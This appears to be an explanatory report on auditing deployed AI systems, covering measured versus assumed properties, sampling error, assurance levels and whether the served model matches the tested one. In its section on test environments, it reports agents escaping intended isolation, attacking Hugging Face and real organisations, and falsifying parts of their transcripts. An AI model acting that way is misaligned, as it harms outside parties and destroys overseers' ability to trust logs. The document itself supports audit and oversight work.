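# Auditing deployed AI systems: assumed and measured properties

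## What an audit of a deployed AI system is, and what it can take for granted

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, by people separate from those who built the system. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety, but they came late to AI. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the field to a 2014 article. The field has grown quickly since. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 alone, and regulators, journalists, law firms and consultancies also carry out audits.

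The auditor is the person or firm that examines, and the auditee is the organisation under examination. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever the auditor relies on to judge the claim. *Audit evidence*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the wording of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which records, statements of fact and other information all count if they are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Because evidence only has to be verifiable, a manager's signed statement can qualify before anyone has checked it, and much of what audits take for granted is unchecked evidence of this kind.

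Birhane and colleagues count auditors from inside the same company as separate, provided that they stand apart from the engineers. They call an auditor internal whenever it has a contract with the auditee, so the term includes a hired outside firm. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "internal" only for a company's own audit staff.

A hypothetical appliance company runs an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions, such as how to install a cooker or clear a blocked dishwasher. The company licenses the underlying model from a developer and adds its own instructions, filters and product manuals. It claims that the assistant gives unsafe advice in at most 1% of conversations, and an outside firm audits that claim once a year.

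Before the firm can begin, somebody has to define "unsafe". In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors with the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion. Their example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the program satisfied another notion of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. For the appliance company, we will call advice unsafe if it contradicts the safety section of the product's manual.

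### The system behind the answers

The company's claim is about the whole deployed system, which includes everything that shapes what users receive. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are one part of that system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts possible changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. Most items in the system and surface layers can change while the weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list that adds items such as memory and personalisation. The table applies these lists to the appliance assistant.

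| Part of the system | What it does | A change that leaves the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | The company asks for shorter answers, and warnings drop out |
| Filters | Block certain questions or answers | An engineer relaxes the threshold for blocking |
| Routing | Sends each conversation to one of several models | Evening traffic goes to a cheaper model |
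| Retrieval | Fetches documents from which the model takes facts | A faulty manual replaces a sound one |
| Tools | Let the model act or look things up | The assistant gains access to wiring diagrams |
| Memory and personalisation | Carry information over from earlier conversations | Customers who once called themselves electricians get fewer warnings |
| Inference budget | Limits the computation spent on each answer | The company halves the limit to save money |
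| Interface | Presents the answer | The phone app cuts off the last paragraph, where the warning stands |

The developer may also change the weights, either by training the model further or by quantising it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. If either company makes a material change at any layer without disclosing it (a silent update), the published audit may describe a system that no customer uses any more.

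A test of the model alone is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the assistant, and it can understate or overstate the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model which refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm inside software that chains many tool calls together. They also note that strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low. So the auditors of the appliance assistant should send their questions through the website, as customers do, or show that their test set-up matches the one in service.

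### Measured, assumed and stipulated properties

A measured property is one that a test of the system itself supports, with a stated method and margin of error. Suppose the auditors draw 1,000 of last month's conversations at random, and engineers grade them against the manuals and find unsafe advice in 6. The auditors have then measured the assistant's rate of unsafe conversations for that month as 0.6%, with a margin of error calculated in the last part of this section.

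An assumed property is one that the audit's conclusion depends on but the auditors did not test. For instance, the auditors took the conversation log from the company and assumed that it was complete.

A stipulated property is an assumed property that somebody has declared to be true, in a contract, a standard or the terms of the audit. For example, the company's licence might state that the developer will not alter the model during the year, and the auditors might report this as an assumption.

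The terms of an audit can establish what words mean, but not what the model does. Once they define unsafe advice as advice that contradicts the manual, people can object that the definition is a bad one, but not that it is false. The developer's promise not to change the model gives the company grounds for complaint if the model changes, but it is evidence that the model has stayed the same only to the extent that the developer has earned trust.

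Every audit relies on assumptions. If auditors test whether the log is complete by comparing it with the web server's traffic records, they assume that the traffic records are complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Even at the third, which would involve years of access to all of a company's models, auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

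So to judge an audit's quality, it is more useful to ask which assumptions its conclusion depends on, and whether anybody could test them, than to count the assumptions.

Auditors can find which assumptions the conclusion depends on by supposing each one false in turn and recalculating the rate of unsafe advice. They assumed that the log's timestamps were right to the minute, but an error of an hour would barely change the rate. They also assumed that the log was complete, and an error there could change the conclusion. The log might omit every conversation in which the customer gave up and telephoned. If these make up 5% of the total and 10% of them contained unsafe advice, the true rate is 0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.07%, and the company's claim is false. Brundage and colleagues use the term "load-bearing assumptions" for assumptions like this one, without which the conclusion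 fails.

The ability to test such an assumption depends largely on access. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where an outsider can only ask questions and read answers, from white-box access to the model's internals and training, with grey-box access in between. The appliance auditors need very little access to check the log. They can hold a few hundred conversations through the website, giving up and telephoning after some of them, and then look for all of them in the log. An outside researcher could hold the same conversations but could not see the log.

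Other assumptions cannot be tested during the audit, such as whether next spring's customers will ask the same sort of question as last month's. The audit report should state such an assumption as a validity condition, meaning one that must keep holding for the conclusion to stand. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions and validity conditions of audit findings openly, and having a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

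### Documents and behaviour

Much of what is called auditing involves no test of a system's behaviour. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and judging how far the organisation meets the criteria. Although a behavioural test would fit this definition, the guidelines cover management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation operates. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026, have the same focus and mainly add material on remote auditing.

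Mökander and colleagues make the same distinction within AI. Governance audits examine how an organisation develops software, what behaviour it rewards and who is responsible for what. Technology audits examine the system itself, partly by testing it repeatedly. Some regimes combine the two. Under the EU's AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe it, the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems examine technical documentation and risk-management procedures and also run tests.

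At the appliance company, an auditor of documents might confirm that a written procedure governs every change to the filter and that a manager signed off on each one. These findings help the auditor judge whether the assistant will still be safe after the next change, which no test of today's assistant can establish. But the documents could be in perfect order even if the assistant gives unsafe advice in 3% of conversations, so the 1% rate is still an assumed property after an audit of documents alone.

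An auditee who knows a behavioural test can prepare for it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner under test than on the road. An auditor who lets the company choose the test questions is assuming that the company is acting in good faith, and the audit's findings probably depend on that assumption.

### One-time, recurring and continuous audits

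Audits can also take place before or after a system goes into service. Mökander and colleagues divide the later ones into snapshot audits, which happen once or at regular intervals, and continuous audits, which follow performance over time. For the appliance company, it helps to split snapshot audits further into one-time and recurring audits. A one-time audit yields a finding about one period. A recurring audit, such as the company's yearly one, yields a series of findings with long gaps between them, which a continuous audit is meant to close.

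The gaps between audits matter because a system's surroundings change even if its owner leaves it alone. Vadlamani and colleagues point to shifts in the incoming data, users who adapt to the system's answers, and unforeseen uses. Customers of the appliance company will ask about heaters in winter and fans in summer, and a new range of gas cookers could bring in more dangerous questions within a week. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would periodically assess slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, carry out a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fast.

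Unlike a one-time audit, a yearly audit allows a comparison with last year, but it can also introduce new assumptions. If last year's auditors tested the log and found it complete, this year's auditors may carry that finding over without testing again, and so assume a property that was measured only for last year's log.

### What a sample can show

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as the statistical problem of watching for violations of a stated limit under uncertainty. The appliance company's limit is 1%, and the uncertainty arises partly because nobody can grade every conversation.

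Suppose the true rate is exactly 1%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain 10 unsafe ones on average, but any one sample may contain 7 or 13 by chance. About 96 samples in 100 will contain between 4 and 16. The difference between a sample's rate and the true rate is called sampling error. With a true rate *p* and a sample of *n* conversations, its typical size is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 0.3 percentage points. Because of the square root, auditors must grade four times as many conversations to halve the error.

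A confidence interval expresses this as a margin around the result. If auditors applied a method for 95% confidence intervals to many samples, at least 95% of the ranges it produced would contain the true rate. For 6 unsafe conversations in 1,000, the standard exact method gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. The measured rate of 0.6% is below the limit, but the range extends above it, so the auditors have not established the company's claim. If they had found 24 in 4,000, also 0.6%, the range would be about 0.4% to 0.9%, and they would have established the claim. A small sample can make a system look much safer than it is. For example, an assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a one in twenty chance of giving no unsafe answers in 300 conversations.

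The auditors also need a rule for when to fail the assistant, and any rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A false alarm occurs when the assistant respects the limit and fails anyway. If the auditors fail it whenever more than 10 conversations in 1,000 are unsafe, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% will fail about 42% of the time, which no company would accept. If they instead fail it only at 17 or more, the false-alarm rate drops below 3%, but an assistant with a true rate of 1.5%, one and a half times what the company claims, would pass about two times in three. The audit's detection probability for that fault, the chance of finding it if it is there, is only about one in three. With the sample size fixed, the auditors can reduce false alarms only by missing more faults, but a larger sample would let them reduce both.

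These figures account only for sampling error. They depend on the assumptions that the auditors drew the conversations at random, that the assistant stayed the same throughout, and that the graders made no mistakes. If the graders miss one unsafe conversation in three, the 4,000 conversations contained about 36 unsafe ones, of which the graders found 24. The rate is then 0.9% and the range extends up to about 1.3%, so a claim that had seemed established is now uncertain.

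## Sorting safety claims into measured, assumed and stipulated

The accuracy of the graders is easy to overlook because the graders are not part of the company's claim. To find such hidden dependencies before they sign anything, auditors can first write the claim as a statement that a test could refute. They then list everything that must be true for their evidence to support it, and mark each item as measured, assumed or stipulated. Finally, they check the assumptions, starting with those that would change the conclusion most if they were false.

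### Writing a claim that a test could refute

No test could refute "our assistant is safe", because the claim includes neither the version of the assistant it covers nor the amount of unsafe advice that would make it false. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi proposes checking whether a public safety statement identifies its object, scope, threshold, evidence and residual risk, among other things. The appliance company's claim has a threshold but is vague about scope. A better version is: "In every month of this year, at most 1% of customers' conversations with the assistant, on the website or in the phone app, contain advice that contradicts the safety section of the product's manual."

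Some precise claims about a model can't be tested by asking it questions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a formal condition for when a property is testable. Let *s*(*h*) be a score between 0 and 1 for how far a model *h* has the property. The property is testable if, for any two models *h*₁ and *h*₂ that the auditor considers possible, *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every input *x* implies *s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂). That is, two models that answer every input alike must get the same score. The paper's models give one fixed answer to each input. A chatbot's answers vary, so for the assistant "alike" has to mean giving each possible answer with the same probability.

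The claim "The developer never trained the model on customers' private messages" fails this condition because two models could give the same answers but have different training histories. Auditors would need the training records to check it. The rate of unsafe advice also fails, though less obviously, until somebody specifies the mix of questions. Two identical assistants will have different rates if one serves owners of gas cookers and the other serves owners of fans. The rewritten claim solves this by referring to the conversations customers actually have.

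A testable property can still take many queries to test. According to Yadav and colleagues, the simplest method, random testing, needs a number of queries proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ), where ε is the frequency of the fault and δ is the chance of missing it that the auditor will accept. With δ at 5%, auditors need about 3 million random conversations to find a fault that occurs once in a million.

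### The list for the customer assistant

Suppose that this year the company refuses to hand over its log, saying customers' messages are private. Instead, it offers the auditors a private copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. The auditors run 4,000 test conversations with the copy, and engineers find unsafe advice in 24 of them. The measured rate is again 0.6%, and the claim looks sound. The table lists what else must be true for the claim to hold. The faults in the third column are invented, and each rate applies only if everything else on the list holds.

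| What must be true | Status | One way it could be false | Monthly rate in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" means contradicting the manual | Stipulated | A definition can be poor but not false | Not applicable |
| The copy gives unsafe advice in 0.6% of test conversations | Measured | Sampling error | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| The company described the copy truthfully | Assumed | It tuned the copy for the audit | Unknown |
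| Safe parts make a safe whole | Assumed | The phone app, with 40% of traffic, cuts off a vital warning in 2% of its conversations | About 1.4% |
| The copy matches the assistant in service | Assumed | 30% of traffic goes to a cheaper model with a rate of 3% | About 1.3% |
| Behaviour stays stable all year | Assumed | In March the company asks for shorter answers, and the rate doubles | 1.2% from March |
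| Test questions resemble customers' questions | Assumed | Gas appliances, with a rate of 6%, make up 15% of real questions but 5% of test questions | About 1.2% |
| The assistant behaves alike when tested | Assumed | Outside tests it omits vital warnings in a further 0.5% of conversations | 1.1% |
| The developer leaves the model alone | Stipulated in the licence | It replaces the model, and the rate rises by half | 0.9% |
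| The engineers grade correctly | Assumed | They miss one unsafe conversation in three | 0.9% |
| The filter blocks nothing | Assumed | It blocks half of the unsafe answers | 0.3% |

The ranking depends on how bad a fault the auditors imagine in each row. They can reduce this dependence by asking how wrong each assumption would have to be to push the rate to 1%. The cheaper model would have to receive about 17% of the traffic, gas appliances would have to account for about 12% of the questions, or the engineers would have to miss 40% of the unsafe conversations. A gas share of 12% would be unsurprising in winter, but it would be surprising if trained engineers missed that many dangerous answers, so the auditors should look into the mix of questions first.

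Small errors can also combine. If the engineers miss one unsafe conversation in four, the true rate is 0.8%. If a new system prompt raises the rate by 30%, it is 0.78%. The claim holds with either error alone, but together they raise the rate to about 1.04% and the claim fails. An auditor who approves each row separately can therefore be wrong about the overall rate.

### Assumptions that recur

Seven assumptions in the table appear in almost any audit of an AI system: that the tested system is the served one, that test inputs resemble real use, that the system behaves the same when tested, that its behaviour is stable, that safe parts make a safe whole, that the instrument is accurate, and that the auditee is truthful. Which of them matter most depends partly on the evidence used. When the auditors graded a sample of the log, the conversations came from real customers using the real assistant,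 so the first three assumptions were mostly satisfied, but the auditors had to trust that the log was complete. If they test a private copy instead, they no longer need the log, but they have to make those three assumptions again.

Even specialists find it hard to show that tests resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. The appliance auditors have an easier task because customers' questions fall into a few dozen kinds. The company could tell them how many questions it receives about each product without revealing any messages, and they could weight their results to match.

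An AI system's behaviour can become less safe even if nobody changes the system. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that assurance from model tests decays fastest, partly because people keep finding new prompts that get past a model's safeguards. This ranking is based on reasoning rather than measured rates of decay, but the mechanism is plausible for any public chatbot.

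Auditors often assume, without noticing, that safe parts make a safe whole, because most available tests examine one part. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and others in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. The paper also reports a search of 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of AI systems interact. The search found 58, about two thirds of which propose a method or discuss one in the abstract rather than apply an existing one. In aerospace, by contrast, auditors must test the whole system for system-level faults. The phone app in the table has such a fault. The model writes the warning and the app displays text as designed, but the customer never sees the warning. Testing the whole system can make results more variable, though. Anka Reuel, who studies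 AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance at each step.

The assumption that a system behaves the same in tests as in deployment fits poorly with the formal definition of testability. If a model can distinguish tests from real conversations, some feature of the input marks the tests, and the auditors have sampled only inputs with that feature. Running more of the same tests will not help. Auditors need test conversations that the model cannot distinguish from a customer's, which usually means using ordinary accounts on the website that customers use.

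Instruments can be wrong in either direction. The engineers in the example miss faults, so the assistant looks better than it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. Anyone who counted a model's failures on those tasks as lack of skill would underestimate its ability.

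Truthfulness ranks first in the table because a false answer from the company can undermine any other row. Truthful answers can also save the auditor a great deal of work. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses applicants' postcodes. The model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and compares the total with a threshold. Given one applicant, the company returns the most similar possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. If the two applicants differ in postcode, the model uses postcode, and the audit ends after one query. The proof requires the company to answer truthfully, so a single lie would defeat the audit.

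### Which way an assumption leans

The assumption in the last row of the table, that the filter blocks no unsafe answers, is conservative because an error in it makes the system look worse than it is. If the filter blocks some unsafe answers, the true rate is lower than the auditors reported. Most of the other assumptions favour the auditee. Frontier AI developers also use conservative assumptions when they test a model with its safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors have access to such versions so that they can see the worst case if the safeguards fail.

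The verdicts an audit can support depend on whether its untested assumptions favour the auditee or count against it. If they all count against the auditee, a pass stands even if some are false, but a fail might be unfair. If they all favour the auditee, a fail stands but a pass might be undeserved. Suppose the auditors had found 60 unsafe conversations in 4,000 on a copy of the assistant that the company had prepared. They could fail the assistant with some confidence, since any tuning by the company would have reduced the number.

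Auditors still have to check that an assumption biases the result in the direction they expect. Ignoring the filter is conservative only if the filter never makes an answer more dangerous, and a crude filter might do so by deleting a paragraph about gas leaks because it mentions explosions. The direction of the bias also depends on the claim. If the company claimed that its assistant answers 95% of questions, ignoring the filter would favour the company, because the filter can block answers.

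Conservative assumptions can also be too pessimistic to be useful. In the earlier audit, where the log is missing 5% of conversations, counting every missing conversation as unsafe raises the rate to about 5.6%, and the assistant fails regardless of how many were actually unsafe. If a check shows that fewer than 0.4% are missing, the auditors can count all of those as unsafe and the estimated rate still stays below 1%. A rough measurement of how many conversations are missing can therefore make the conservative assumption usable, even if the auditors don't know what those conversations contained.

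### Abstraction errors

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead readers who apply its conclusion to something larger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms. They focus on frontier AI companies, but each form has a counterpart at the appliance company.

Portfolio blindness means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the rest. A frontier company has many versions of its models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. The appliance company might run a second assistant for its repair staff, with most warnings removed, and let some shops offer it to customers.

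Configuration drift means that the audited settings differ, or will soon differ, from those in service, for example when evening traffic goes to a cheaper model.

Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. This can happen across conversations as well as components. A customer might get half of a dangerous procedure in one chat and the other half in another, with nothing objectionable in either.

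Boundary mismatch is a security problem in which a company protects its public service well but leaves its internal stores exposed. At a frontier developer, the main worry is theft of the model's weights, because a thief can run them without the public safeguards. At the appliance company, it might be tampering with the folder of manuals the assistant takes its facts from. If any contractor can edit that folder, a month of excellent test results is little evidence that next month's advice will be good.

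Brundage et al. conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. That seems right for the developer of a general-purpose model, since harm can come from systems the public never sees. The appliance auditors have a narrower claim to check and can deal with most of these errors by naming the system they examined and listing the ones they left out.

### What each level of assurance still assumes

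Brundage and colleagues turn this reasoning into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. The paper gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Access and duration | Main methods | Estimated cost | What auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some deliberate attempts to provoke failures, a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are true, its documents match its practice, and it conceals nothing |
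| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | The sampled areas represent the rest, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, accounting for computing power | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
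| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Verification of the hardware itself, attacks on the verification tools, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion, and well-studied cryptography has no hidden flaw |

The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and negligence but are unlikely to find fraud. From AAL-3 upwards, they also try to detect deliberate concealment. A reader who suspects the company of lying therefore gains little from an AAL-2 audit, however long it took.

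Brundage and his co-authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. No published audit appears to have claimed AAL-2 by early October 2026. METR lists several assessments done in partnership with AI companies in 2026, including a Frontier Risk Report for February and March. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise from August to October. Neither list gives an assurance level for these assessments. *The Launch of AVERI*, which introduces Brundage's institute for AI verification and evaluation, describes audit pilots as planned.

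The absence of a claim is only weak evidence that an audit fell short, because auditors may have met some or all of the requirements without using the label, or under a confidentiality agreement. No official body exists to confirm a level. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that a group of experts will advise California in November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

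### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026, two AI developers discovered that something they believed about their test environments was false. Both were testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Such a test is safe only if the agents cannot reach real targets.

OpenAI meant its agents to be fully isolated from one another. But METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. All the agents could install software from one shared store, which, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users apart. Either OpenAI did not check the isolation beforehand, or its check missed this channel. An engineer could have measured the isolation directly by running two harmless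 programs in separate environments. One program would leave a marker in every service that both could use, and the engineer would count how many markers the other could read, which should be zero.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler assumption. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Testers could have checked the assumption by trying to connect to outside addresses from inside each test machine and counting the successes. Anthropic says that validating all internet access paths beforehand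 would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

It is usually better to test whether an assumption holds than to wait for signs of harm from its failure. Trying to connect from a misconfigured machine would probably have exposed the open path at once. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad runs among the 141,006.

These cases also show a weakness in ranking assumptions only by how much they affect the conclusion. Internet access might have changed the models' test scores slightly, so the assumption that the models were isolated would have ranked low. But the harm fell on outsiders. Auditors who run tests with dangerous tools also need to rank assumptions by what could happen during the test if each one is false.

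Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models got out of their environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas its own models used an open path. Checking known paths doesn't rule out unknown flaws, and no routine inspection finds them all. For that part of the risk, it is sensible to make the conservative assumption that isolation will fail at some point, and to monitor what the agents do.

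Anthropic's account also bears on another recurring assumption, that models always behave the same in tests and in use. Its three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised this and carried on, one persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and one stopped. The last model stopped after concluding that its target was real, which is a reason to doubt the assumption, although Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

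METR's investigation rested on assumed and stipulated items. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators spent six days on site and depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, though a small fraction of the activity was still missing. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making a different command appear in place of the one that ran. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale, but it gives auditors a reason not to assume that a system's log accurately records what happened.

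### When to accept an assumption

Auditors can't test everything, and there are good reasons to stop short of trying. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) cite trade secrets, data privacy and security, and auditors' limited money and expertise. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that full access to the whole model-building process is often unnecessary. One of their reasons is that auditors can definitively attribute evidence from queries to the AI system. This is true of the system that answered the queries, but it is a separate assumption that customers use the same system. The appliance company's private copy shows how much can depend on that assumption.

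Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which, as in law, whoever disputes the starting presumption carries the burden of proof. The choice of presumption is a stipulation, and it can decide the result. For example, an audit might sample 1,000 conversations to test whether an assistant's rate of unsafe conversations is within a limit of 1%. If the auditors presume that the assistant complies, they fail it only at 17 or more unsafe conversations, the stricter of the two thresholds worked out earlier. If they presume that it does not comply, the company needs 4 or fewer to pass at a similar standard of proof. If the sample contains 5 to 16 unsafe conversations, the verdict depends on which presumption the auditors chose.

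The case for refusing an assumption is strongest when the assumption is easy to check and the party that benefits from it also controls the evidence. Both conditions are common. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind two new laws on AI evaluators, pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Even evaluators that decline a fee still depend on those companies. METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

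Confidentiality is a better reason to limit who sees information than to leave it unchecked. Auditors can inspect sensitive records on the company's premises, or ask for totals instead of individual messages. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. In terms of the table, the auditors would replace an assumption that favours the company with a conservative one. This gives the company less incentive to withhold information, since doing so would count against it.

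For the appliance company, the auditors should check that the private copy matches the public website, since they can hold conversations through the website and compare the results with little effort. They should also check the phone app, which might take an afternoon. They can ask for a monthly count of questions by product and have a second engineer regrade a few hundred conversations. But they can't verify the developer's promise to leave the model alone, because no test in January can establish what the developer will do in June. They have to accept that promise for now and list it as a validity condition.

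## Checking that the system in service is the one that was tested

Comparing the private copy with the public website is a small example of a general problem. Customers can rely on a safety evaluation only if the system they use is the one that was tested, or close enough to behave the same way. The evidence for this is the chain of custody, a term courts use for the record of who held an exhibit between the crime scene and the trial.

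Two main assumptions connect the appliance assistant in service to the versions that were tested. The company assumes that the model it reaches through the developer's API, the interface through which other firms' software sends questions to a hosted model, is the version the developer evaluated. The auditors tested a private copy of the assistant, and they assume that the website serves the same version.

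### How the chain breaks

A provider might deliberately replace the tested model with a quantised version to save money, or with a smaller model at busy hours. Some resellers appear to have swapped the model altogether. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) at unofficial firms that sell access to well-known models. Two of these firms sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers resembled those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which come from other developers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.8% of the 24 endpoints failed the identity check.

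The system in service can also change without the developer intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok three times. During such an episode, an honest developer could wrongly assure the appliance company that nothing had changed, so the company needs more than the developer's honesty.

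A model's name can also fail to identify the version in service. Many providers offer an alias, a fixed name that they point at whichever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall trace how DeepSeek moved the alias deepseek-chat, available since May 2024, through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A company that wrote the alias into its software in 2024 would have changed models several times without changing its code. Although DeepSeek published these changes, an evaluation that names only "deepseek-chat" doesn't identify which model was tested.

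Different hosts can also offer different systems under the same model name. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall designed the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of the chain an outsider can verify. It has 29 questions in seven groups, on topics such as version names, changelogs and the link between safety evaluations and served models. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts on four further questions. They recorded more than 270 items of evidence from public documents,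 terms of service and ordinary API responses.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one version (a snapshot) | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
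| Lets an outsider match a served response to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Anthropic is the only partial success. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's safety tests, states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they don't describe the served model alone. These figures are conservative in the sense of the previous section, so they are more useful for judging the worst case than for matching the tested model to the served one.

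GPT-5 is well documented but still lacks a chain linking the system tested to the one in service. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety scores for variants named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who found a worse score through the API could not tell whether OpenAI's result was wrong or belonged to another snapshot.

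Even if the card named the snapshot, API customers could not confirm from the name alone that they were using the system that was tested. The name in an API response is the provider's assertion, and it would be the same if the provider had loaded the wrong weights by mistake or changed the filter that morning. Chatbot customers have less information, since none of the seven providers that run a chatbot states which dated snapshot it uses.

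Total scores ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4. Small differences between totals deserve little weight. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author later checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the providers independently. If the two chatbot questions that don't apply to Cohere are excluded, it overtakes OpenAI by 62.9% to 62.2%. The zeros in the table are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one. They also stress that a low score means a lack of public evidence and doesn't imply misconduct. Many of the documents date from May 2026 or earlier, and providers may have changed their practice since.

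### Content hashes

The simplest fix is to label the model with a content hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. In practice, files that differ by even one bit have different hashes. An evaluator could publish the hash of the weights it tested, and anyone with access to the served weights could compute their hash and compare the two.

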